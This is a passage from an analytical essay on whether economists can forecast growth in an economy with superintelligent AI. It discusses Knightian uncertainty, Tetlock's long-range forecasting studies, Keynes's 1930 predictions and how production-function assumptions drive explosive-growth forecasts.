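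The forecast that little will change does no better. Farnam Street quotes Popper's remark that watching a single caterpillar develop, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. The world has had only one industrial history, and its growth of 2 or 3 percent a year so far does not rule out a similar transformation over the next century.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

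The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker who knows from experience what share of bottles will burst, but not which ones, faces risk and can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a new kind of factory faces uncertainty, because the decision is close to unique and nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on the outcome. Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing such uncertainty, which economists now call Knightian.

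Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he called the weather only moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote of these matters, "We simply do not know." The last example is very close to what Trammell and Patel are trying to forecast, though it covers a shorter period.

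The two men's reasoning implies that nobody can attach a well-founded probability to what happens in an economy with superintelligence. Doing so would require either a known mechanism, as with dice, or a long record of similar cases, and such an economy offers neither. The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that a probability only expresses how strongly someone believes something, as their bets would show, and people can bet on unique events. This answers the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't make any particular number well founded, which was Knight's concern.

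*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a way to measure how much of an estimate is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the degree to which the evidence supports a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. At most four sides can have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, which represents the three sides you haven't seen.

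Lohn shows that the same probability can reflect very different amounts of evidence. A person who gives a 25 percent chance of catastrophe may mean that the evidence supports it to degree 0.25 and counts against it to degree 0.75, with nothing unknown. They may also mean support of 0.001 and opposition of 0.003, with the remaining 0.996 unknown. The ratio is the same, so the probability is still 25 percent. The AI experts' median of 25 percent for a year of growth above 15 percent could reflect either case, and the tournament's probability question does not distinguish between them.

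Knight and Keynes thus rule out well-founded numbers, including low ones, but they don't rule out other claims. Someone who knows that two sides of a die are blank knows something, even if three sides are unseen. Keynes also wrote that people cope with uncertainty by assuming that the present is a much better guide to the future than an honest look at the past would suggest. He saw this as a convention that allows business to carry on, and did not think it was knowledge.

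### Radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, brought this kind of scepticism to AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. He sees AI as a change of that order, so he thinks nobody can predict its long-term or even medium-term effects, though people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly". He concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the right response and that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely.

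Cowen also argues that the long period without radical technological change in which most living Americans grew up is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because AI offers great benefits and may help with other dangers, and because China may get there first if America waits.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander considered three readings of Cowen's argument and found none convincing. All three readings also apply to economic growth with little change.

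The base rate for an AI disaster depends on which past events people compare it with. On one view, such disasters are rare, so when we are uncertain we should assume the chance is low. But Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, an event with no base rate. For AI, people can choose among several. No major invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a chance near zero, but each time a more intelligent human species appeared, its predecessor died out, which suggests a chance near 100 percent. Bloggers call arguing over such comparisons "reference class tennis". Economists can also choose between comparisons when they forecast growth. Electricity and computers never took American growth far above its usual rate for long, whereas farming and industry each raised world growth many times over.

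The second reading is that disaster is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1 percent. Alexander objects that people can make the list as long as they please, and that its entries are not equally likely or equally specific. But suppose there were a hundred detailed economic futures with a 1 percent chance each, and thirty of them included a year of growth above 15 percent. Each future would be unlikely, as Cowen says, but the chance of such a year would be 30 percent. Someone can be radically agnostic about which scenario will happen and still be fairly confident in a broad claim that many of them share.

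The third reading treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander's example is the early weeks of Covid, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people and took that as evidence that it did not.

These replies refute the inference from ignorance to safety, but Alexander isn't quite fair to Cowen, who also appeals to the end of a calm period in history, the benefits of AI and competition with China. Each of these is a forecast, though, as is his opening claim that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. If he infers that claim from fire and printing, he is using a base rate, and others may use their own base rates.

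Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which is to give a statement a 50 percent chance if you know nothing about it, has problems as well. Consider three statements about the fastest year of growth this century, that it will be below 5 percent, between 5 and 15 percent, or above 15 percent. The rule gives each a 50 percent chance, so the chances add up to 150 percent when they should add up to 100. It works only when there is one natural way to divide the possibilities, and growth rates can be divided in many ways. Lohn's method avoids the contradiction by giving each statement a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, but those values are of little use as a forecast.

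How much Cowen's historical examples prove also depends on whether the effects being forecast are immediate or long-run. A commenter quoted in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* objected that unforeseeable long-run consequences don't prevent technical predictions about immediate ones, since engineers can say in advance that a particular design of nuclear power plant might melt down. Similarly, a competent bookseller in 1460 could have predicted that the printing press would make books cheaper, though nobody could have predicted the Wars of Religion. Some forecasts about superintelligence, such as a fall in the price of office work, resemble the one about books, while Trammell and Patel's claim about who will own the galaxies is more like predicting the wars.

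Cowen's argument at least applies to forecasts of continuity as well as forecasts of radical change. He explicitly rules out stasis, so nobody can cite his agnosticism in support of 2 percent growth forever.

### Numbers too weak for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that governments owe the public a justification when they restrict people's freedom, and so should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past cases, deduction from a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. In their view, human extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and no forecaster's record shows skill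 with events this rare.

In practice, a track record can't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 percent, so G overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to be 95 percent sure of F outscoring G. It would take about a trillion with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The number rises with the fourth or sixth power of 1 divided by G's minimum, depending on the scoring rule.

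The same paper accepts forecasts of AI's economic effects, meaning effects on jobs or spending in the coming years, and calls them "more achievable and meaningful". Explosive growth falls somewhere between those effects and extinction, so we should consider the paper's three routes in turn.

Induction from past growth helps a little. National economies have grown by more than 15 percent in a year, as Guyana's did in 2022 when its oil production took off, but never because machines replaced workers. Deduction helps more than it does in forecasting extinction, because economists have a theory of growth. Korinek and Suh's figure of 18 percent growth follows from four numbers that anyone can inspect and dispute, but the theory may not fit an economy with superintelligence.

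Nobody can supply a set of comparable questions from which to build a track record. The puzzle about rare events hardly arises here, because the tournament's probabilities of 2.5 and 25 percent are far from one in a million.

A reader objected to Narayanan and Kapoor that if the forecasts are worthless, they can't be confident in their own view that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They replied in a footnote that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That political principle may be a good one, but it concerns how to act when probabilities are this weak, not whether they exist or which outcome is more likely. A finance ministry that projects 2 percent growth to 2075 faces the same uncertainty, because it has an excellent reference class if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology but none if it doesn't.

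### Ordinary economics in a strange place

Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, takes the opposite view to Cowen. *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Hanson applies standard economics, physics and computer science to the society of these copies, or "ems". Because anyone can copy a willing worker cheaply, wages fall close to the cost of running an em. Since workers no longer take twenty years to raise, the economy can double every month or so. He answers the objection that nobody can know such things with several hundred pages of consequences that others can check for mistakes.

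Supply and demand are very general. The argument about wages depends on copies being cheap, firms competing, and enough ems being willing to work for little, not on workers having bodies. But Hanson also chose the strange future that is easiest to analyze, because his ems are human minds with human motives, running fast. Vinge observed in 1998 that copied brains, in their most conservative form, give only weak superhumanity. *The Age of Em* is therefore a good answer to the claim that economists can say nothing about radically different societies, but a weaker answer to Vinge's claim about minds of another kind.

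Ordinary methods can still forecast very fast growth. In the same 1998 debate, Hanson argued against Vinge's very rapid takeoff. He wrote that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its then current rate, output would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. That sceptical figure works out to 41 percent growth a year, more than the 30 percent for which people now call Aschenbrenner wild.

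Yudkowsky parodied the participants at the time in mock-biblical verses. Each recognised the Singularity in the terms of his own trade, and the economist found that it would proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace". The parody is partly fair, since the economist Tyler Cowen now seems to have lost faith in his trade's instincts. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) reports that the last chapter of his new monograph is about why marginalism, the habit of explaining prices and wages by the value of one more unit, will dwindle. According to New Savanna, Cowen laments that intuitions trained on marginalism no longer seem to work in economics. Failing intuitions are a reason to check derivations more carefully, but they don't make the derivations wrong.

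### What people can still know

Each argument allows some kinds of claim, and those kinds differ a good deal in strength. From the safest to the weakest:

1. Accounting identities hold in any economy, because they follow from definitions. Every dollar that someone spends on output is a dollar of income for someone else. If workers' share of income falls to 5 percent, the other 95 percent must go to the owners of property or to the state. A forecast in which machines produce a hundred times today's output and nobody has the income to buy any of it contradicts itself. No discovery, and no superior mind, can change this. But the identities don't reveal who the recipients are, or whether the law will count an AI among them.

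2. Physical limits come next, since they could fall only if today's physics is badly wrong. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use growing by 30 percent a year would reach that total in about 35 years, and at 2 percent it would take about 450. Expansion into space would help less than one might think. Even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so after a century it would be growing by 3 percent a year. These limits apply to energy and materials. They cap real GDP only if each unit of output needs some minimum amount of either, and since GDP depends on what people value, nobody can be sure of that.

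3. Conditional statements are as good as the steps between condition and result, and some have very few steps. If machines can do every task as well as people, if buyers don't care who does the work, and if employers are free to choose, then no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs. That puts a ceiling on wages. It leaves open how high the ceiling is, because a machine's cost, measured in the goods it would buy, depends on how productive capital turns out to be. Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18 percent needs more steps, including a guess about how patient savers are. The claim that owners' share of income approaches 100 percent needs capital to go on accumulating for ever, which is what Albrecht disputes. The chess argument supports conditional claims too, as long as the forecaster states what the machines want and which rules they must obey.

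4. Institutions and tastes come last. In 1937, anyone trying to answer Keynes's question about wealth-owners in 1970 would have had to foresee a world war, the nationalisation of Britain's coal mines and railways, and the end of most private industry across eastern Europe. No economic model of the time contained these things. Whether AIs may own property, whether voters will tax capital heavily, and whether a government will still be able to collect the tax are questions of the same kind, with minds of unknown aims added. Tastes are hardly better. Trammell's invented economies show that measured growth can be fast or slow with the same technology, depending on what people want next, and much of what they will want does not exist yet. Vinge, Popper and Keynes all have their strongest case here. It applies equally to the assumption, common in long-range budgets as well as in essays about the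 far future, that today's property and tax laws will still be in force.

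## How have long-range forecasts fared?

In the 1960s and 1970s, governments, the United Nations and think tanks published hundreds of forecasts for the year 2000, and anyone can now check them. They show how well people forecast in practice, whatever Vinge, Popper and Knight ruled out in principle. If they were accurate, that would be some reason to give weight to forecasts about 2060, even those nobody can check yet.

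### Forecasts that nobody can mark

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) describes Luke Muehlhauser's search for evidence on how well long-range forecasts have fared. He did the work for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation whose grants may take decades to produce results. Most of the arguments he had seen were collections of anecdotes, with optimists listing successful forecasts and pessimists listing failures. He looked for studies that had scored large numbers of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, considered scoring some himself, and eventually paid for a new study. He learned little from any of this, and he gives seven reasons why.

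One problem in judging long-range forecasts is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but it did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another from the same year predicted "general immunization" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. By contrast, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air in 2000 at 380 parts per million. The true figures were about 6.1 billion and 370 parts per million, so both forecasts were roughly 3 percent too high.

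Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast had 400 cities passing a million people by 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser hired could not find a count for that exact year. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, so their calibration usually cannot be checked. Few exercises allowed a comparison with a simple rule, such as extending the past trend, so it is usually unclear whether the questions were hard. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever checked the results. Very few studies could show which methods had helped. Muehlhauser was also unsure how much of this applied to his colleagues' forecasts, which they make quickly and often about events with no clear base rate.

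Anyone who audits today's forecasts of AI and growth in 2060 will have similar trouble, because few include a plan for checking their accuracy.

### Hit rates

The study that Muehlhauser paid for, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), was by Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. It began with 17 documents that Muehlhauser had chosen for their seriousness and effort, one of which contained no forecasts of its own. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from the rest and managed to verify 435. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that meant any time from 1997 to 2003.

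By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. Mullins estimated that random guessing would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. Population forecasts did well, with 56 successes out of 135, followed closely by technology forecasts, with 47 out of 128. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 out of 91, slightly worse than guessing.

Mullins's test does not support her conclusion that every forecasting method beat guessing. She assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess and looked for evidence to the contrary, which small samples seldom provide. Forecasts made by asking experts succeeded in 10 of 58 tries, or 17 percent. Extending a measured trend succeeded 49 percent of the time, and it clearly did beat guessing.

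The hit rates hardly changed with the time horizon, at 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for those of 11 to 20 years and 36 percent for longer ones. But the rule allows a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year one, so errors could grow steadily without lowering the hit rate. An earlier study with several of the same people, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), did find that shorter forecasts were more accurate. It compared nine attributes that might affect accuracy, using a sample that Mullins puts at 300 forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Numerical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. This matters for AI because a forecaster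 can be right about the end state but wrong about the date by decades.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's results. Her team treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some odd judgments. For example, they marked a 1975 forecast about NASA's deep-space antennas in 1985 as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Muehlhauser also found the 21 percent guessing rate unconvincing. Economic forecasts did worse than population forecasts, and this is harder to dismiss because the same rule applied to both. However, about half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did relatively badly on other subjects too.

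Forecasts about computers, and perhaps about military technology, have done better than most. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain why. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) rates a group of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as quite accurate. Forecasts about computers may have done better because computing got cheaper at a steady rate for decades. If so, people may be better at forecasting what machines will be able to do than how the economy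 will respond, and the high-growth forecasts depend on both.

### Twenty-five years ahead, scored in 2022

Better evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s and 1990s he collected thousands of predictions from political experts, mostly for one to five years ahead. He also asked small groups about much later outcomes, though few people expected to find any skill 25 years out. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

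Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group considered 21 possible nuclear powers, including a catch-all for terrorist groups and other sub-national actors. For each, they gave the probability that it would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes and secessions over the same periods. Tetlock classed people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work. By that standard, there were 4 nuclear specialists in 1988, and 11 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists in 1997. The rest were well-educated generalists.

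India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders changed within 25 years. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
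| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base rates in the table are hard to beat because they use the true frequency of change over the following years, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Even so, the nuclear specialists had half the base rate's error at 25 years. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons.

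The nuclear proliferation forecasts for individual countries show where the specialists' advantage came from. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports that specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India chances of 71 to 75 percent over 25 years, while generalists gave them 51 to 54 percent. Specialists gave Taiwan 1 percent and generalists 7 percent. Both groups put Iran near 50 percent. Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps where causes are regular, but not so regular that everybody can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each. Expertise helps less with border changes, which have many different local causes.

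Tetlock and his coauthors acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of 10 points, so people had to round small risks, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Most importantly, Tetlock chose variables that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and he and his coauthors concede that a sceptic could attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period of history.

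One event could easily have reversed a ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5 percent that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been, the specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Superforecasters who gave explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance would likewise score worse than forecasters who gave it a higher chance if it happened.

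The study somewhat weakens a common claim that expert forecasts are worthless beyond five years. Tetlock himself wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser rechecked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points on longer ones, mostly of three to five years.

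### Keynes's grandchildren

None of the nuclear or border questions was about economic growth. The best-known long-range forecast of growth comes due in 2030. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", published in 1930 as the Depression was setting in, Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also thought that people would work only about 15 hours a week, and mainly because they were not used to idleness.

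Keynes's 1930 forecast that the standard of life would rise four- to eightfold over a century implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Real GDP per head is a reasonable stand-in for the standard of life. In the United States it is now between seven and eight times its 1930 level on the official figures, and in Britain it is about five times. The United States may finish slightly above his range, partly because 1930 was already a bad year. Measured from 1929, its rise so far is about sevenfold.

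Keynes's forecast was more accurate than an extrapolation of British growth and about as accurate as one of growth in the United States, the richest country. British output per head had grown by about 1 percent a year between 1870 and 1913, and at that rate it would have risen less than threefold in a century. The American trend since 1870, nearly 2 percent a year, would have given about a sixfold rise.

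Muehlhauser's complaints also apply to Keynes, who stated no probability and whose term "progressive countries" is vague. Argentina was about as rich as Germany in 1930, and its output per head has since risen less than threefold. Japan was much poorer, and its output per head has grown more than tenfold. A strict judge would have to decide whether either country counted. Keynes also concluded that the economic problem might be solved within a century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has quadrupled. A scorer would set that conclusion aside because its assumptions failed, but Keynes's growth figure still turned out about right.

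The 15-hour week that Keynes forecast for 2030 has not arrived. British full-time workers averaged about 47 hours a week in the late 1920s and average about 37 now. The current average is about 32 if part-time workers are included, so hours have fallen less than halfway to 15 with only a few years left. Americans in private employment average about 34.

Slow growth doesn't explain why Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week failed. If Americans worked 15 hours a week at today's output per hour, GDP per head would still be more than three times its 1930 level, but they mostly chose higher incomes over shorter hours. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food and shelter, from needs that people feel only in comparison with their neighbours, and he expected absolute needs to be met. He did not foresee how much people would want things that nobody could buy in 1930, such as antibiotics and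 mobile phones. Employers may also be partly responsible, since many good jobs are offered only full-time.

Claims about an economy with superintelligence have the same two parts, how much machines could produce and what people will do, want and allow once they have that output. Keynes was a great economist who thought carefully about both, but he was right only about the first. One essay is weak evidence, especially one remembered because of its author, but his mistake was about tastes, which are among the hardest things to know about a distant economy.

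Paul Samuelson, author of a widely used American economics textbook, got a growth forecast wrong because he misjudged Soviet institutions. In 1961 he presented a graph on which the Soviet economy would eventually overtake the American one. According to an account quoted in *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), later editions of the textbook repeated the analysis but kept pushing the date back, to between 2002 and 2012 by 1980, and Samuelson never acknowledged the earlier failures. In 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, he was still citing its economy as proof that a command economy could work.

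### How wide are statistical forecasts of growth to 2100?

Economists who now forecast growth over a century give a wider range than Keynes did. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, surveyed experts and fitted a statistical model to past growth. Their median forecast is that world GDP per head will grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the spread follows a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that growth will average between 1.0 and 3.2 percent a year. Over 90 years, the lower rate would make people about two and a half times as rich, and the higher rate would make them about 17 times as rich.

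*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) uses data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Combining the countries narrowed the forecast ranges, but the hundred-year paths still showed "very wide uncertainty". The paper also found that some poor countries have been catching up so slowly that they might not catch up within a century. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to stop poor countries from catching up, but a country's failure to do so would be weak evidence for their prediction, since it could happen without full automation.

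Neither range comes close to including explosive growth. Suppose GDP per head grows at 2 percent a year until 2045 and then at Korinek and Suh's 18 percent until 2100. Average growth from 2010 would be about 11.5 percent a year, more than eight standard deviations above the median in Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus. On a bell curve, the chance of that is far below one in a trillion. That figure is not a credible probability that machines will transform growth, because it comes from applying a bell curve to a period in which nothing like that happened. The ranges describe how uncertain growth is if the future resembles the past century.

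### A change of regime

Most of the successful forecasts in this record are about things that change slowly, such as population, nuclear status and growth in rich countries, under arrangements that lasted. Superintelligence might end those arrangements, so the record may be a poor guide to the economy that follows.

There is still a case for using forecasters' track records. Tetlock and colleagues point out that giving no weight to people with good records means being certain that a break with the past has wiped out everything they know. The past century also had major upheavals, and Keynes's growth forecast survived the Depression and a world war. The specialists who forecast well on nuclear weapons did so by knowing a short list of conditions. Full automation also has conditions that people can list: machines must be able to do the tasks, they must do them more cheaply than workers, and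 someone must build enough of them. A person who knows a lot about each condition should forecast better than one who doesn't, even if the result is unprecedented.

The nuclear study also contains a good argument for the other side. Its 1988 list of possible nuclear powers left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were then part of the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union broke up three years later, both had thousands of nuclear warheads on their soil, which they later gave up. Both appear on the 1997 list. The 1988 forecasters lost no points for failing to foresee one of the biggest nuclear events of the period, because nobody had asked them about it. A change of regime can make a list of questions obsolete, and the score covers only the questions on the list.

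Leading economists missed the most recent change in the world economy's growth regime, the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote between 1776 and the 1820s, while Britain was industrialising, and all three expected growth to end in a stationary state as land or investment opportunities ran short. They were extrapolating from every earlier economy they knew about. This is only one case, but there are hardly any others to compare it with.

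To find a base rate for an economic revolution, a forecaster must choose a reference class, and that choice can affect the forecast more than any evidence. In Tetlock's nuclear study, 12 percent of the countries on the two lists acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years. If he had included every country in the world, the rate would have been about 1 percent, and forecasters would have earned excellent scores by correctly ruling out easy cases such as Fiji. He used his judgement to choose plausible candidates before anyone made a forecast, which is much harder to do for economic revolutions.

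People who agree on the cases can still disagree about whether to count by years or by economic growth. Suppose the Industrial Revolution is the only change of regime since farming began about 12,000 years ago. If such changes are equally likely in any year, the chance of another before 2100 is about 0.6 percent. But changes arguably depend on economic activity, since more people and more output mean more chances to invent something. World output doubled about eight times between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution and has doubled about seven times since, so there has been one change in 15 doublings. At 3 percent growth, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, which makes the chance of another change roughly one in five.

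These two answers come from the same history and the same single event, but they differ by a factor of about thirty. They are near the superforecasters' 2.5 percent and the AI experts' 25 percent, though neither group necessarily reasoned this way. Choosing whether to count in years or doublings requires a theory of what makes economies grow, and economists have fitted several such theories to the same historical data.

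## Why do models fitted to the same past predict such different futures?

To get numerical forecasts from a theory of growth, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantity of machines and workers. They choose its parameters to reproduce past data, then calculate output with far more machines. Very different formulas fit the past data, but their forecasts diverge widely.

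### Two economies that look alike

A common choice is the function with a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how easily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 0.8 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.8. "Constant" means that this number stays the same however many machines there are. The formula is:

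Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, σ is the elasticity, and a is capital's share of income at the starting point. Suppose that today K, L and Y all equal 1, capital's share is 0.4 and labour never changes. With an elasticity of 0.8, the effect of 10 percent more capital works out like this:

1. r is (0.8 − 1)/0.8 = −0.25, so 1/r is −4.
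2. K^r is 1.1^−0.25 = 0.97645.
3. The sum in brackets is 0.4 × 0.97645 + 0.6 = 0.99058.
4. Output is 0.99058^−4 = 1.0386, a rise of 3.86 percent.

With an elasticity of 1.25, r is 0.2, 1/r is 5, and the same steps give 3.91 percent.

| | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital rises 10%:** output | +3.86% | +3.91% |
| Capital's share of income | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| **Capital rises 1,000-fold:** output | 4.9-fold | 50.7-fold |
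| Wages | 7.3-fold | 23-fold |
| Capital's share of income | 11% | 73% |
| **Most that output can ever reach** | 7.7-fold | No limit |

Whether output has a limit depends on the sign of r. When r is negative, K^r shrinks towards zero as capital grows, leaving only the labour term, so output can't pass 0.6^−4, or 7.7. When r is positive, K^r grows without limit, and so does output. Wages rise more in this second economy, even though workers' share of income falls, because total output grows enough to outweigh the smaller share.

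After a 10 percent rise in capital, output in the two economies differs by only 0.05 percentage points, and statisticians often revise growth figures by more than that. If they measure growth with a typical error of 0.3 points, one such observation would favour the true elasticity by about 1.015 to 1 on average, and it would take about 160 to reach odds of 10 to 1.

A longer record is of limited help. Capital per worker has grown many times over since 1800, but technology has also changed, and machines may have improved faster than workers or the reverse. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that one economy's history cannot reveal both the elasticity and the direction of technical change without further assumptions. To get around this, economists compare firms and industries or track how income shares respond to prices, and most of their estimates are below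 one. But those estimates describe firms that have automated only some tasks. Once machines can do every task as well as people, the elasticity is effectively infinite, whatever it was before.

### Acemoglu's list of tasks

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71 percent productivity gain from AI over ten years does not depend on an elasticity. He used Hulten's theorem (1978), which holds that, for small changes, the gain in an economy's productivity equals the share of the economy affected times the average cost saving there. By his figures, about a fifth of American tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate about a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. An average cost saving of about 15 percent on that share gives 0.71 percent.

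Even if AI did those tasks for free, the same calculation would give only 4.6 percent over the decade. The result therefore depends heavily on the list of tasks, which Acemoglu took from research on the AI of around 2023. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and calculated 0.7 points a year, about ten times his original estimate.

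Newspaper versions of the argument count more sectors as ones where AI will raise productivity. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) puts manufacturing, law and banking together at about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would add only 20 percent to output. That is right for a single doubling at today's prices, but the article gives no reason to think that care homes and building sites won't also become more productive. A forecaster who expects capable robots within the period will not accept the argument.

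### Weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti do allow the list to grow. In their model, output requires many tasks, and plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with infinitely fast dishwashers still serves only as many dinners as its cooks can prepare. Economists call a limiting task like cooking a weak link, or bottleneck.

The elasticity of substitution here, σ, is between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows the result for software, which is 2 percent of GDP, and for all cognitive work, which is a third.

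| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% (the paper prints 18%) |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Two kinds of evidence support a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. Studies of substitution between capital and labour nearly always find an elasticity below one, and a review that pooled them argued for 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper bound, because firms also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of business income going to owners of computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent now, although computing power has grown enormously. If tasks substituted easily for one another, that share should have risen. I would give the computer evidence more weight than anything learned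 from a 10 percent change, except that it comes from machines that mostly help office workers do their jobs, and machines that take over those jobs may have a different effect.

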